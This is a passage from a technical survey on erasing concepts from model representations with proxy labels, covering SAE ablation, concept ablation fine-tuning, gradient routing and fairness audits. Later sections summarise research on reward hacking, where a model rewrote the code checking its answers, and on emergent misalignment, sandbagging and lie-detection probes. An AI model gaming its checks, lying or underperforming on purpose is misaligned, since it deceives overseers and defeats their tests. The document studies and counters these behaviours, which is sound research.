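5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still ablated.

They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows how often its predictions matched each person's profession and how often they matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance. The last column gives the profession accuracy for the group where it was lowest.

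| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

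Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier whose only inputs are a representation's similarities to a set of concept vectors. The two comparison methods that used gender labels had an unfair advantage, because they used the balanced data to find the neurons or features that contributed most to predicting gender. SHIFT still matched the method that used labels to choose features on average, and did better on the worst group. The researchers gave up on applying SHIFT to single neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

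The gender column describes the classifier's predictions, and Marks and colleagues did not train an attacker to recover gender from the edited representations. The retraining step partially substitutes for that test. Gender would have predicted the labels perfectly during retraining, yet the new classifier barely used it. However, profession also predicted the labels perfectly, so the classifier may have ignored gender information that remained in the representations.

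### Deleting words works as well

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* shows that the test was easy. After pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biographies, a linear classifier trained on an early layer of the same model reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% for the worst group. That is about as good as SHIFT with retraining, and it doesn't require an SAE. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting words gave only 86.5%.

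De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender from biographies after gendered words were deleted. SHIFT has one advantage over deleting words because inspecting the features may reveal an unwanted correlation that nobody had suspected.

The same post also reports results from ablating only some of the 55 features. Ten of them came from the embedding layer, where the model first turns words into vectors. Ablating only those 10 gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 76% from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 58.5%.

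The SAE equation shows why an incomplete selection leaves the concept readable. If S is the set of ablated features, the covariance that remains in that representation is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X',Z)=\sum_{i\notin S}\mathrm{Cov}(f_i,Z)\,v_i+\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,Z).$$

If ten features contribute equally to the gender difference and point in directions at right angles to one another, finding and ablating only eight of them leaves √0.2, or about 45%, of the covariance. An eraser fitted on true labels would remove all of it without anyone having to identify the features. Ablation can also remove too much, because setting a feature to zero deletes everything it encodes, including anything unrelated to gender.

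A person's description of a feature is itself a proxy label. Someone who reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly may call it "female pronouns", although other kinds of text might activate it more weakly. These errors are hard to measure because we have no correct descriptions to compare against.

The method used to shortlist features also matters. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated SAE features in Google's Gemma-2-9B to reduce stereotypes. Selecting features by attribution, which estimates their effect on the model's output, worked better for stereotypes about race, gender and professions, while selecting them by correlation worked better for bias about education. The attribution-based ablations preserved the model's ability to recognise demographics from names. This was the study's aim, but it means a shortlist based on biased decisions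 can miss the features that encode the concept itself.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after training, while *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the same idea to a language model during fine-tuning. The method, CAFT, is meant for cases where the training data fit both a wanted and an unwanted generalisation, and the developer has no examples that distinguish the two.

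To find candidate directions, the researchers either used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features or fine-tuned the model normally and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the difference between its activations before and after, which gave the main directions of change. With both methods, they read examples that scored high on each direction and picked out the unwanted directions. They used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts.

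They then fine-tuned the original model again while projecting the chosen directions out of its activations. The projection also blocks gradients along these directions, so the model can't learn the task by using them. They switched the projection off after training, so CAFT makes the model less likely to rely on the concept for the new task but doesn't erase the concept from the finished model.

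The main test was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some of the chosen directions were active on text about violence, illegal activities or secrets. CAFT with PCA reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a factor of 6 in Mistral Small, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples left the models much more misaligned than CAFT did at the same level of code vulnerability. Directions picked by a person worked better than random or top-ranked ones.

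Other tests used multiple-choice tasks whose training data always contained a misleading clue. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun and ignore the association between gender and profession. When the researchers reversed the clue at test time, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. SAE features worked better than PCA on these tasks but worse for misalignment.

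CAFT failed when the wanted and unwanted concepts were closely related. In one task, the model had to distinguish questions about subject–verb agreement from questions about pronouns, and the researchers could not find features that separated the two. They also warn that a model may learn to bypass the projection or generalise in another unwanted way. Automated descriptions of features would save labour but were less reliable than human ones.

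It is not fully clear why CAFT works. Setting a direction to zero can shift the average activation and change the model's behaviour before any fine-tuning. LEACE avoids this by subtracting the mean before projecting. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers edited the activations but let gradients through, which worked almost as well as CAFT in one model and had no effect in the other. In the second model, blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. It is therefore worth checking how the projection changes the model before fine-tuning with CAFT.

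### Gradient routing

Routing methods control where a network stores what it learns. In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues multiply the gradients by weights that depend on the example. A weight of zero stops an example from changing a chosen part of the network, and a weight of one lets training proceed as usual. The forward pass stays the same.

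They trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. They added neurons to the model, made it learn from the labelled forest stories mainly in those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. Brief fine-tuning on other stories then repaired some of the damage.

Training treated forest stories without a label as ordinary stories, so they could change the whole network. Filtering removes the labelled stories before training, but the model also still learns from the unlabelled ones. Whenever some labels were missing, routing still removed more of the ability than filtering did. With complete labels, filtering was the method most robust to retraining on forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at the stories it was meant to keep, in proportion to how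 much data the researchers routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to a process they call absorption. The labelled stories create features in the extra neurons that also activate on unlabelled forest stories and help to predict them, so training is less likely to produce the same features in the rest of the network.

Absorption can extend a narrow label to a broader concept, but the user doesn't control how far it extends. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate. Afterwards, the words most aligned with that coordinate included "Sacramento", but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". Deleting the coordinate could therefore damage the model's knowledge of other states.

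They also routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the relevant neurons was not selective by itself, since it raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on general text and then retrained it on two virology examples, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on general web text, so the final model had lost more virology than general ability.

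### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the concept and treats each piece of text according to its label:

| Training text | Reserved part during the forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the concept | On | Reserved part only |
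| Confidently labelled as something else | Off | The rest only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | All |

Training with the reserved part switched off prepares the model to work without it. The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations, which also disrupted learning in the layers before them. SGTM instead calculates all gradients normally and discards those for parameters that should not change.

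To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and removed Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or parts of words). After the removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second number to the first leakage, and here it was 0.7%. Leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled and was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. Filtering always has a leakage of 100% by this definition.

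In a wider test that also included false positives, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, except when the labels covered every Spanish story. Its advantage was greatest when the labels covered 40–80% of those stories, but it usually predicted English slightly worse. The labelling errors were random, which is also the easiest kind of error for an eraser to handle.

A test on Wikipedia used more realistic labels. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain biology. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a higher number means the method removed more.

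| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to related subjects. The filters improved performance on general topics because they replaced the removed articles with others. The removal was also hard to reverse. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model, whereas a model edited after training needed 13 million. But the same classifier chose the biology test articles and the training labels, so the result is weak evidence about biology that the classifier misses.

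### Larger models and labels with blind spots

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. The method adds a small removable module for each of several subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity. With complete labels, it closely matched filtering at every model size. With labels for only half the data, the model without the relevant module predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. Routing therefore removed more than filtering, but the model kept much of its ability to predict those subjects.

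Missing labels are more dangerous when they follow a pattern. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating. The labels come from a monitor that flags some forms of cheating and always misses others. The paper's method, GRAFT, adds two small modules to a model and freezes the model's original parameters. Unflagged examples change both modules, while flagged examples change only one, which the researchers delete after training.

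In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles and could rewrite the code that checked its answers. A monitor flagged an answer only if the model had replaced the check with one that always passes. Penalising flagged answers stopped this, but the model learned to remove a rule from the check instead, which it did in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, it cheated in 1.6% of its answers, compared with 4.7% before this training. But the unmonitored forms of cheating never became common during training with GRAFT, so this test doesn't show that deleting a module removes them.

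Six smaller tests provide better evidence. In some, the model used unmonitored forms of cheating throughout training, and deleting the module still suppressed those forms. But these tests also penalised flagged cheating in part of the training, so routing was not the only safeguard.

Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which involved cheating, and labelled a random 20% of the cheating sessions. When they instructed the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%, and one trained with the same modules but without routing cheated on about 80%. The differences were much smaller without the instruction. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method.

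The evidence for absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters. Ward and colleagues did not find such a clear separation in exploratory tests, and they warn that GRAFT fails if what the module learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating. A demographic proxy that covers only part of the concept would have the same problem. For example, routing tweets labelled by dialect might not capture other signs of race. None of these four studies tested a demographic concept.

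### Losing an ability is different from losing a concept

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text or how often it misbehaves. A model that can no longer write Spanish may still represent that a text is in Spanish, and a probe could detect this.

Cloud and colleagues came closest to testing this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to encode the digits 0–4 in one half of its representation and 5–9 in the other. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5–9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The second half had therefore lost most of the information that distinguishes those digits from one another. But an attacker could probably still tell that a digit was between 0 and 4, because the decoder's output for those digits was so different from its output for 5–9. Someone who wants to hide whether a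 concept is present needs to test whether an attacker can detect its presence.

### Which method fits which problem

Choosing features by hand is the better option for an existing model, particularly when the concept and the task always occur together. Deleting obvious words is worth trying first because it takes little effort and gives a baseline that the features have to beat. If the goal is to make the concept unreadable, features should be selected from several layers, and an attacker should then try to recover the concept from the edited representations.

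Routing suits a developer who is about to train a model and has reliable labels for only part of the data. When labels are nearly complete, filtering is simpler and usually harms other abilities less. Adding modules to an existing model avoids training from scratch, but deleting them removes only what the model learned while they were attached. On two other coding tests, deleting GRAFT's module returned the cheating rate to roughly that of the original model. Any concept the original model already represents would stay in its frozen parameters.

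Testing any of these methods requires some examples that don't follow the usual correlation between the concept and the task label. A few dozen female professors and male nurses would be enough to detect a classifier that relies on gender as much as the original one in the SHIFT experiment, which classified only 24.4% of its worst group correctly. Showing that little information about gender remains would take far more examples.

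## Checking what is left after erasure

The usual evidence that an erasure worked is that a probe can no longer predict the label. If the label is a proxy, this result doesn't show whether the concept was erased or only the proxy. A fuller audit has six checks, starting with the easiest to run. There is little point in running the others until the eraser passes the first.

### A held-out probe for the proxy

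One way to check is to train a new probe to predict the proxy label from the erased representations, then test it on people whose data was not used to fit the eraser or the probe. If the probe beats chance, the eraser probably had too few labels, stopped too early or contains a bug.

Running this test on the data used to fit a linear eraser is pointless. LEACE gives every class the same mean on that data, so the best linear probe outputs a constant and its AUC is exactly 0.5, however bad the labels are. He et al. got exactly 0.5 for all 85 pairs of facial attributes, but a linear attacker reached 0.54–0.55 on new photographs. Cross-validation within the fitting data doesn't help. The class means are equal over the whole dataset, so any difference between them in the training folds is reversed in the held-out fold, and the probe tends to score slightly below chance.

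Even a perfect held-out result can't show whether the eraser removed only the proxy, because the eraser and the probe rely on labels with the same errors. In the invented example with 1,200 authors, race could still be predicted from the representations after dialect no longer could.

### Fresh attackers on the true-label sample

This check can reveal proxy-specific erasure. Train at least one linear and one nonlinear attacker to predict the concept itself, and test them on true labels. The number of test labels needed depends on the smallest leak worth detecting. With two equally large classes, a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting an attacker whose real accuracy is p, it is

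$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5+0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2 .$$

| Attacker's real accuracy | True labels needed for testing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
| 51% | 15,500 |

The attacker also needs labels to train on, and this is often the tighter limit. Suppose an erased representation has 768 whitened coordinates, the classes are normally distributed, and the best possible linear attacker would have 65% accuracy. An attacker that estimates the class means from 620 true labels would reach only about 55%. Compressing the representation to 20 principal components would raise this to about 64%, but only if those components contain the remaining information about the concept.

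A second proxy can supply more training labels, leaving all the true labels for the test. If the proxy's errors are random, 100,000 labels with a 30% error rate are about as useful for training as 16,000 true ones and would bring the attacker to 63%. The proxy used to fit the eraser won't work for this, because the eraser has already removed the information that predicts it.

One kind of attacker can miss information that another finds. On the tweets where Simai and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attacker beat chance by 7 points, a neural network beat chance by less than 3. But trying several attackers raises the risk of a false alarm, to about 14% for three independent tests at the 5% level. Correcting for this raises the number of test labels needed from 620 to about 880. Alternatively, one can choose the best attacker on separate validation data and test only that one.

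He and colleagues did this, and they also kept each patient's images on one side of every split so that attackers could not succeed by recognising individuals, a possibility that was part of the dispute over attacks on adversarially trained networks. They used a permutation test to measure the noise in an attack. On the radiographs, where few images showed a tube without pneumothorax, an attack had to exceed a conditional AUROC of 0.578 to count as leakage. On the much larger set of celebrity photographs, the threshold was 0.523.

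If the concept correlates with the task, the attackers should also be run within each task class. Pont and Garth found that most erasers that met their limit for overall linear leakage on the biographies still leaked a lot of gender information within professions.

The concept may still be present even if an attacker fails to beat chance. If the attacker scores 51% on 620 people, the 95% upper limit on its true accuracy is about 54%. An auditor should report that limit, along with the attackers tried and the number of labels each one trained on.

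### A second proxy with different errors

A second proxy can also serve as a test label, which helps when the true-label sample is too small to detect a weak leak. Its errors should come from a different source than the first proxy's. If the eraser was fitted on dialect, surnames are a reasonable choice as long as they don't appear in the text. Another dialect classifier would be a poor choice because it would probably miss many of the same Black authors.

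Random errors in the proxy labels make the leak harder to detect. If 30% of the labels are wrong, an attacker who predicts the concept correctly 55% of the time matches them only 52% of the time (0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3). Detecting the leak therefore takes about 3,900 labels instead of 620, which is practical if the labels are nearly free.

The standard proxy for race in the United States is BISG, which combines the racial composition of a person's neighbourhood with census figures on the racial composition of each surname. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the surname figures with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. The resulting probabilities were accurate and well calibrated on US voter files, the 1900 census and the Lebanese voter registry, so similar proxies are now possible in countries that don't publish surname figures of this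 kind.

Keeping the probabilities is better than assigning each person to their most likely group. When Chasalow and colleagues used BISG to assign each Florida voter to one group, they overestimated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities instead underestimated it by 1.4 points.

The concept may be gone even if attackers can predict the second proxy, because they may have learned something specific to that proxy, such as the region a surname comes from. Testing the same attackers on the true labels shows whether what they learned also predicts the concept.

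### The same tests in another setting

An eraser may remove a concept only in the form it took in the fitting data. Suppose gender lies along one whitened direction in biographies and along a direction 30° away in cover letters. An eraser fitted on biographies would leave half the difference between the class means in the cover letters, because sin 30° is 0.5.

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) measured a large effect of this kind in image generators. SLD, a method for preventing nude images, failed on 14.1% of prompts similar to those it was tuned for but on 85.5% of explicit prompts, so testing it only on the similar prompts would have greatly overstated how well it works. Another method, RECE, which edits the model's weights, failed on 1.4% of each set.

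The attackers have to be retrained on data from the new setting. An old attacker may fail there only because the remaining information now lies in a different direction.

### Task performance and related attributes

A check for collateral damage should include the original task classifier, a retrained linear classifier and a retrained neural network, because their results can differ widely, as they did for pneumothorax on the radiographs.

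Averages can hide the damage that erasure does. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues broke down the effect of erasing part of speech by type of word. LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy by 68 percentage points on determiners, such as "the", and by 60 on conjunctions, but did not change it on verbs. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that an audit which reports only aggregates can record a fairness gain that came from making the model worse for everyone. The gap between men and women is zero whether the true positive rate is 60% for both or 80% for both, so an audit should report each group's rate alongside the gap.

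Erasure with a proxy may also remove other attributes that correlate with the proxy. If dialect is the proxy for race, these include informality, topic and signs of income. To test for this, researchers can train a probe for each attribute before and after erasure and compare the scores separately within each true class. If informality becomes much harder to predict within the group of Black authors, the eraser has probably removed more than race.

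In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether losing a concept explains a drop in task performance. They attached the erased concept's correct label to each edited representation and fine-tuned the output layer. Erasing syntactic role from BERT cut its accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 7%, and adding the labels raised it to only 74%, which means the eraser had also removed other information. Adding labels to the unedited model raised its accuracy too, by 3 to 4 points, so the fair comparison is with an unedited model that has the labels.

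If the eraser used proxy labels, the labels added back should still be the true ones. Adding back the proxy labels would also restore information that the eraser should not have removed.

### Removing random directions

Elazar and colleagues also devised a control that compares an erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. The erasure counts as evidence only if it does more damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues later used this control on BERT, and the same comparison works for fairness gaps.

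Comparing an eraser with random removal is unreliable when the eraser removes almost every dimension. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions for fine-grained part of speech. Accuracy fell to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% after random removal, so BERT seemed to use part of speech. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, INLP removed 765 dimensions and did less damage than random removal, which reversed the conclusion.

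When LEACE erases a two-class concept, the matching control removes a single random direction. That direction contains about 0.1% of the whitened variance, so removing it changes almost nothing, and any real damage from erasing the concept will look specific to that concept. A stricter control is to erase an unrelated attribute that probes can predict about as well as the concept. Nonlinear erasers don't remove a fixed number of directions, so the nearest equivalent to the random-direction control is to fit the eraser on shuffled labels.

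### Correcting gaps between proxy groups

Auditors often also measure whether a classifier treats groups alike, and with proxy labels they can only compare the proxy groups. Each proxy group is a mixture of the true groups. If the classifier's output is independent of the proxy label once the true class is known, the measured gap is too small by a factor that depends only on the mixture:

$$\text{measured gap}=\big[P(Z=1\mid A=1)-P(Z=1\mid A=0)\big]\times\text{true gap}.$$

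With two equally large classes and a 30% error rate in each, the factor is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a measured gap of 4 percentage points means a true gap of 10. Dividing by 0.4 also makes the margin of error 2.5 times as wide.

For a TPR gap, the shares have to come from the task class being measured. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the *Bias in Bios* test data. If 30% of the gender labels were wrong at random, women would make up 28.5% of the surgeons labelled as women and 6.8% of those labelled as men. The factor would be about 0.22, so a measured gap of 4 points would mean a true gap of about 18 points.

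### Why the correction fails when errors follow features

If the errors depend on features that the classifier uses, the measured gap contains a second term:

$$\text{measured gap}=\big[P(Z=1\mid A=1)-P(Z=1\mid A=0)\big]\times\text{true gap}+\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(f,A\mid Z)]}{\mathrm{Var}(A)},$$

where f is the classifier's output. Suppose half of a group of authors are Black, and a dialect label is wrong for 30% of Black authors and 30% of white authors. A classifier responds only to dialect. It accepts 40% of the authors labelled as African-American English speakers and 60% of the others, whatever their race.

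The measured gap is 20 points. The true acceptance rates are 46% for Black authors (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60%) and 54% for white authors, so the true gap is 8 points. Dividing the measured gap by 0.4 gives 50 points, which is much further from the true gap than the uncorrected 20.

After an erasure, the correction can also miss a gap. In the example with 1,200 authors, a third of each dialect group has the remaining feature. A classifier that accepts only authors with that feature has a measured gap of zero, and because the correction only divides this gap by a factor, the corrected gap is also zero. But the classifier accepts 67% of Black authors and no white authors. The correction therefore can't detect proxy-specific erasure, the most important failure for an audit to detect.

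In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, with average car insurance premiums for people of the same age and gender in their ZIP code. They then inferred each voter's race from name and address, using an extension of BISG that includes first names. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters.

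| Group | Self-reported race | Expected if misclassification only mixed the groups | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Inferred race exaggerated the gap for Black voters and understated the other two. The factor for Black voters is 1.71/2.66, or 0.64, so dividing the $3.42 by it to correct the estimate would give about $5.30, twice the true gap. The errors depend on location, because the method tends to assign people to the most common group in their neighbourhood, and premiums also depend on location. After Xin and colleagues controlled for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was $1.74 with self-reported race and still $2.27 with inferred race.

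Whether the assumption holds depends on how the disparity arises. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a simulation of lending fees by a researcher named Pace. In that simulation, a BISG-based estimate seemed unbiased when the lender added a fee directly because of race, but it was clearly biased when the disparity arose indirectly. An erased representation is probably closer to the indirect case, since any remaining disparity is likely to come from features that correlate with the concept.

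Chasalow and colleagues recommend BIRDiE, a method that assumes the outcome is independent of a person's name once race and location are known. That assumption would suit the insurance data better, because the premiums depend on location but not on surnames. It is also plausible for a text classifier whose input never includes names.

When there are several groups, a proxy can measure some differences much better than others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested a race proxy on the Adult records, which also include recorded race. For the combination of groups that the proxy distinguished best, the estimated income disparity was 0.034 with a standard error of 0.017, close to the 0.028 from recorded race. The weakest combination had about a thirtieth as much usable variation, so an accurate estimate for one combination does not show that the others are accurate.

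### Correcting with several weak proxies

Zhu and colleagues correct gaps without true labels and allow the proxy's errors to depend on the classifier's prediction. Let T_k(z,a) be the share of people with true class z and prediction k who receive the proxy label a. Then

$$P(A=a,\,f=k)=\sum_z T_k(z,a)\,P(Z=z,\,f=k).$$

We get the left side of the equation by counting. With three proxies, we can estimate T_k and the true classes' shares from the frequencies of the combined labels, as described earlier. Solving the equation then gives the number of people in each true class who receive each prediction, and therefore the gap. The method assumes that errors are independent and that all three proxies have the same error rates.

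The first test used COMPAS and seven models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Three programs that infer race from names served as proxies for whether a defendant was Black. The table compares using one set of error rates for everyone with using separate rates for each prediction.

| Model and measure | True gap | Proxy groups | Corrected, one set | Corrected, separate sets |
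|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score, positive predictions | 0.257 | 0.151 | 0.228 | 0.220 |
| Support vector machine, positive predictions | 0.254 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.147 |
| Neural network, positive predictions | 0.232 | 0.135 | 0.187 | 0.153 |
| Neural network, true positive rate | 0.236 | 0.107 | 0.202 | 0.095 |

Correcting with one set of error rates improved every estimate, though all remained too low. Using separate sets requires weaker assumptions about the classifier but gave worse estimates, and for three of the seven models the estimated TPR gap was less accurate than with no correction. A likely reason is that the three programs read the same names and make some of the same mistakes.

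The second test used CelebA, where the task was to predict smiling and the attribute was gender. Zhu and colleagues had only one proxy, a gender classifier with 92.6% accuracy, so they used the labels of similar photographs in place of the other two proxies. When they added random errors until the proxy was right only 58% of the time, the gap in positive predictions measured without correction was off by 78% of its true value. One correction reduced this error to 9%.

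However, with a different image model for finding similar photographs, the correction with separate error rates gave a TPR gap about two and a half times the true one. When the proxy had no added errors, the uncorrected TPR gap was off by 3%, and the correction with one set of rates raised the error to 12%.

Zhu and colleagues recommend the correction when the proxy is wrong at least 15% of the time or the gap is likely to be at least 0.1. They suggest a chi-squared test as a rough check of whether the proxies are independent. Two useful proxies for the same concept are always associated across the whole population, so the test is informative only within a true class, which requires true labels. Anyone with these labels can also estimate T_k directly.

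### Matching results to diagnoses

In the table, "readable" means that an attacker beats chance on people it was not trained on.

| Result | Likely diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy is readable by a linear probe | Too few labels, or a bug | Confirm that the probe is at chance on the fitting data, then fit on more labels |
| The proxy is unreadable, but the concept is readable by a linear attacker | Proxy-specific erasure | Find out which features the errors follow, then improve the labels or add other signals of the concept |
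| The proxy and the concept are readable only by nonlinear attackers | Expected limit of a linear eraser | Use a nonlinear eraser if other people will train classifiers on the representation |
| The concept seems unreadable, but a second proxy is readable | A leak too weak for the true-label sample, or features specific to the second proxy | Train attackers on the second proxy and test them on more true labels |
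| The concept is readable only in a new setting | The eraser removed a form of the concept specific to the fitting data | Refit on data from both settings and test on a third |
| The concept is unreadable overall but readable within task classes | Global erasure of a concept correlated with the task | Decide whether people may infer the concept from the task, and erase within task classes if they may |
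| Task performance falls much more than after random removal | The concept or the proxy's errors correlate with the task | Compare the proxy's error rates between task classes, and try erasing within them |
| Task performance falls about as much as after random removal | The eraser removes too many dimensions | Switch from INLP to LEACE, or remove fewer directions |
| The gap between proxy groups closes, but the gap between true groups doesn't | Errors that follow features the classifier uses | Report the gap from true labels and don't apply the correction factor |
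| Nothing is readable and the task is intact | No leak large enough for this audit to detect | Report the upper limit on accuracy, the attackers tried and the settings tested |

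## Removing deception from a language model

Deception means intentionally giving someone a false impression. An annotator can check whether a model's statement is false, but it is much harder to tell whether the model knew it was false or intended to mislead. Researchers therefore use proxy labels that each cover part of deception, and directions fitted to one label often work poorly on other kinds of deception. Several interventions make models lie less, but a model that lies less may still represent the concept of deception.

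### What the available labels record

Suppose a car dealer's chatbot has a record showing that a car was once in a crash. If it tells a customer that the car has never been damaged, it is lying. If it says only that the car passed its last inspection, it may deceive the customer with a true statement. If the record is wrong and the chatbot repeats it, the chatbot says something false without deceiving anyone on purpose. The common proxy labels differ on these cases.

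| Proxy label | What it covers | What it misses | What else it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Outright lies | Omissions and misleading truths | Honest mistakes |
| The model was told to lie | Falsehoods told on request | Deceit the model chooses for itself | Obedience and the wording of the instruction |
| The model plays a deceitful character | Deceit with a motive and an audience | Deceit outside a fictional frame | Fiction and the character's tone |
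| Another model judges the answer deceptive | Deceit that is visible in the text | Deceit that depends on hidden beliefs | The judge's own habits |
| The model contradicts a belief it stated earlier | Falsehoods told under pressure | Most omissions | Random changes of answer |

A probe trained on labels for false statements can fail to identify even falsehood reliably. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained on true and false statements misclassified the negations of those statements.

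Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential design for instructed lies in 2025. They prompt the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the same factual sentence in both cases, such as one about the blue whale. A probe learns to predict from the activations which prompt preceded the sentence. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't use the truth of the finished sentence.

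Judge models make errors that depend on features of the answer. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, labelled 120 answers by hand and agreed with a GPT-4.1 Mini judge on 85% of the fabrication labels and 82% of the omission labels. The judge sometimes marked an answer as an omission because it left out details that the user didn't need. An eraser fitted to such labels could remove information about how complete an answer is.

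The last label in the table is the closest to a true label for lying. In MASK, a benchmark that Scale Labs built with the Center for AI Safety, researchers ask the model what it believes and then test whether it contradicts this under pressure. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to collect about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. A GPT-5 judge that reviewed the labels with full information changed about 25% of them.

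Many of the doubtful labels concerned sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them. The first labels counted every switch towards the user's opinion as sycophantic, but models also switch answers at random. If random switches are equally common in both directions, the number of switches away from the user's opinion is a rough estimate of the number of random switches towards it. In an invented dataset with 120 switches towards the user's opinion and 50 away from it, about 50 of the 120 are probably random, so about 42% of the positive labels are wrong.

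Even a real contradiction may not be a lie, because a model playing a company's press officer might represent different beliefs in that role, a possibility Hopkins and colleagues take from Smith, Chughtai and Nanda. Training a model to lie doesn't solve the problem either. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving show that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier tests on them hard to interpret. They built 13 replacements whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. For example, one model reasons about the user's gender and then denies knowing it.

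### Transfer from one kind of deceit to another

The original probe for instructed lies transferred well. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it had an AUC above 0.96 on tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). But when they trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, its AUC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets and was 0.518, close to chance, on sandbagging.

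To find out why performance varied, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The result for Llama 3.3 70B was almost the same. They conclude that the prompts capture an intent to deceive, and that different prompts capture different intents. On MASK questions whose answers the model knew, a prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697. But they picked the best prompt for each dataset after seeing the results. The single prompt that did best on separate validation data raised the overall average only to 0.721.

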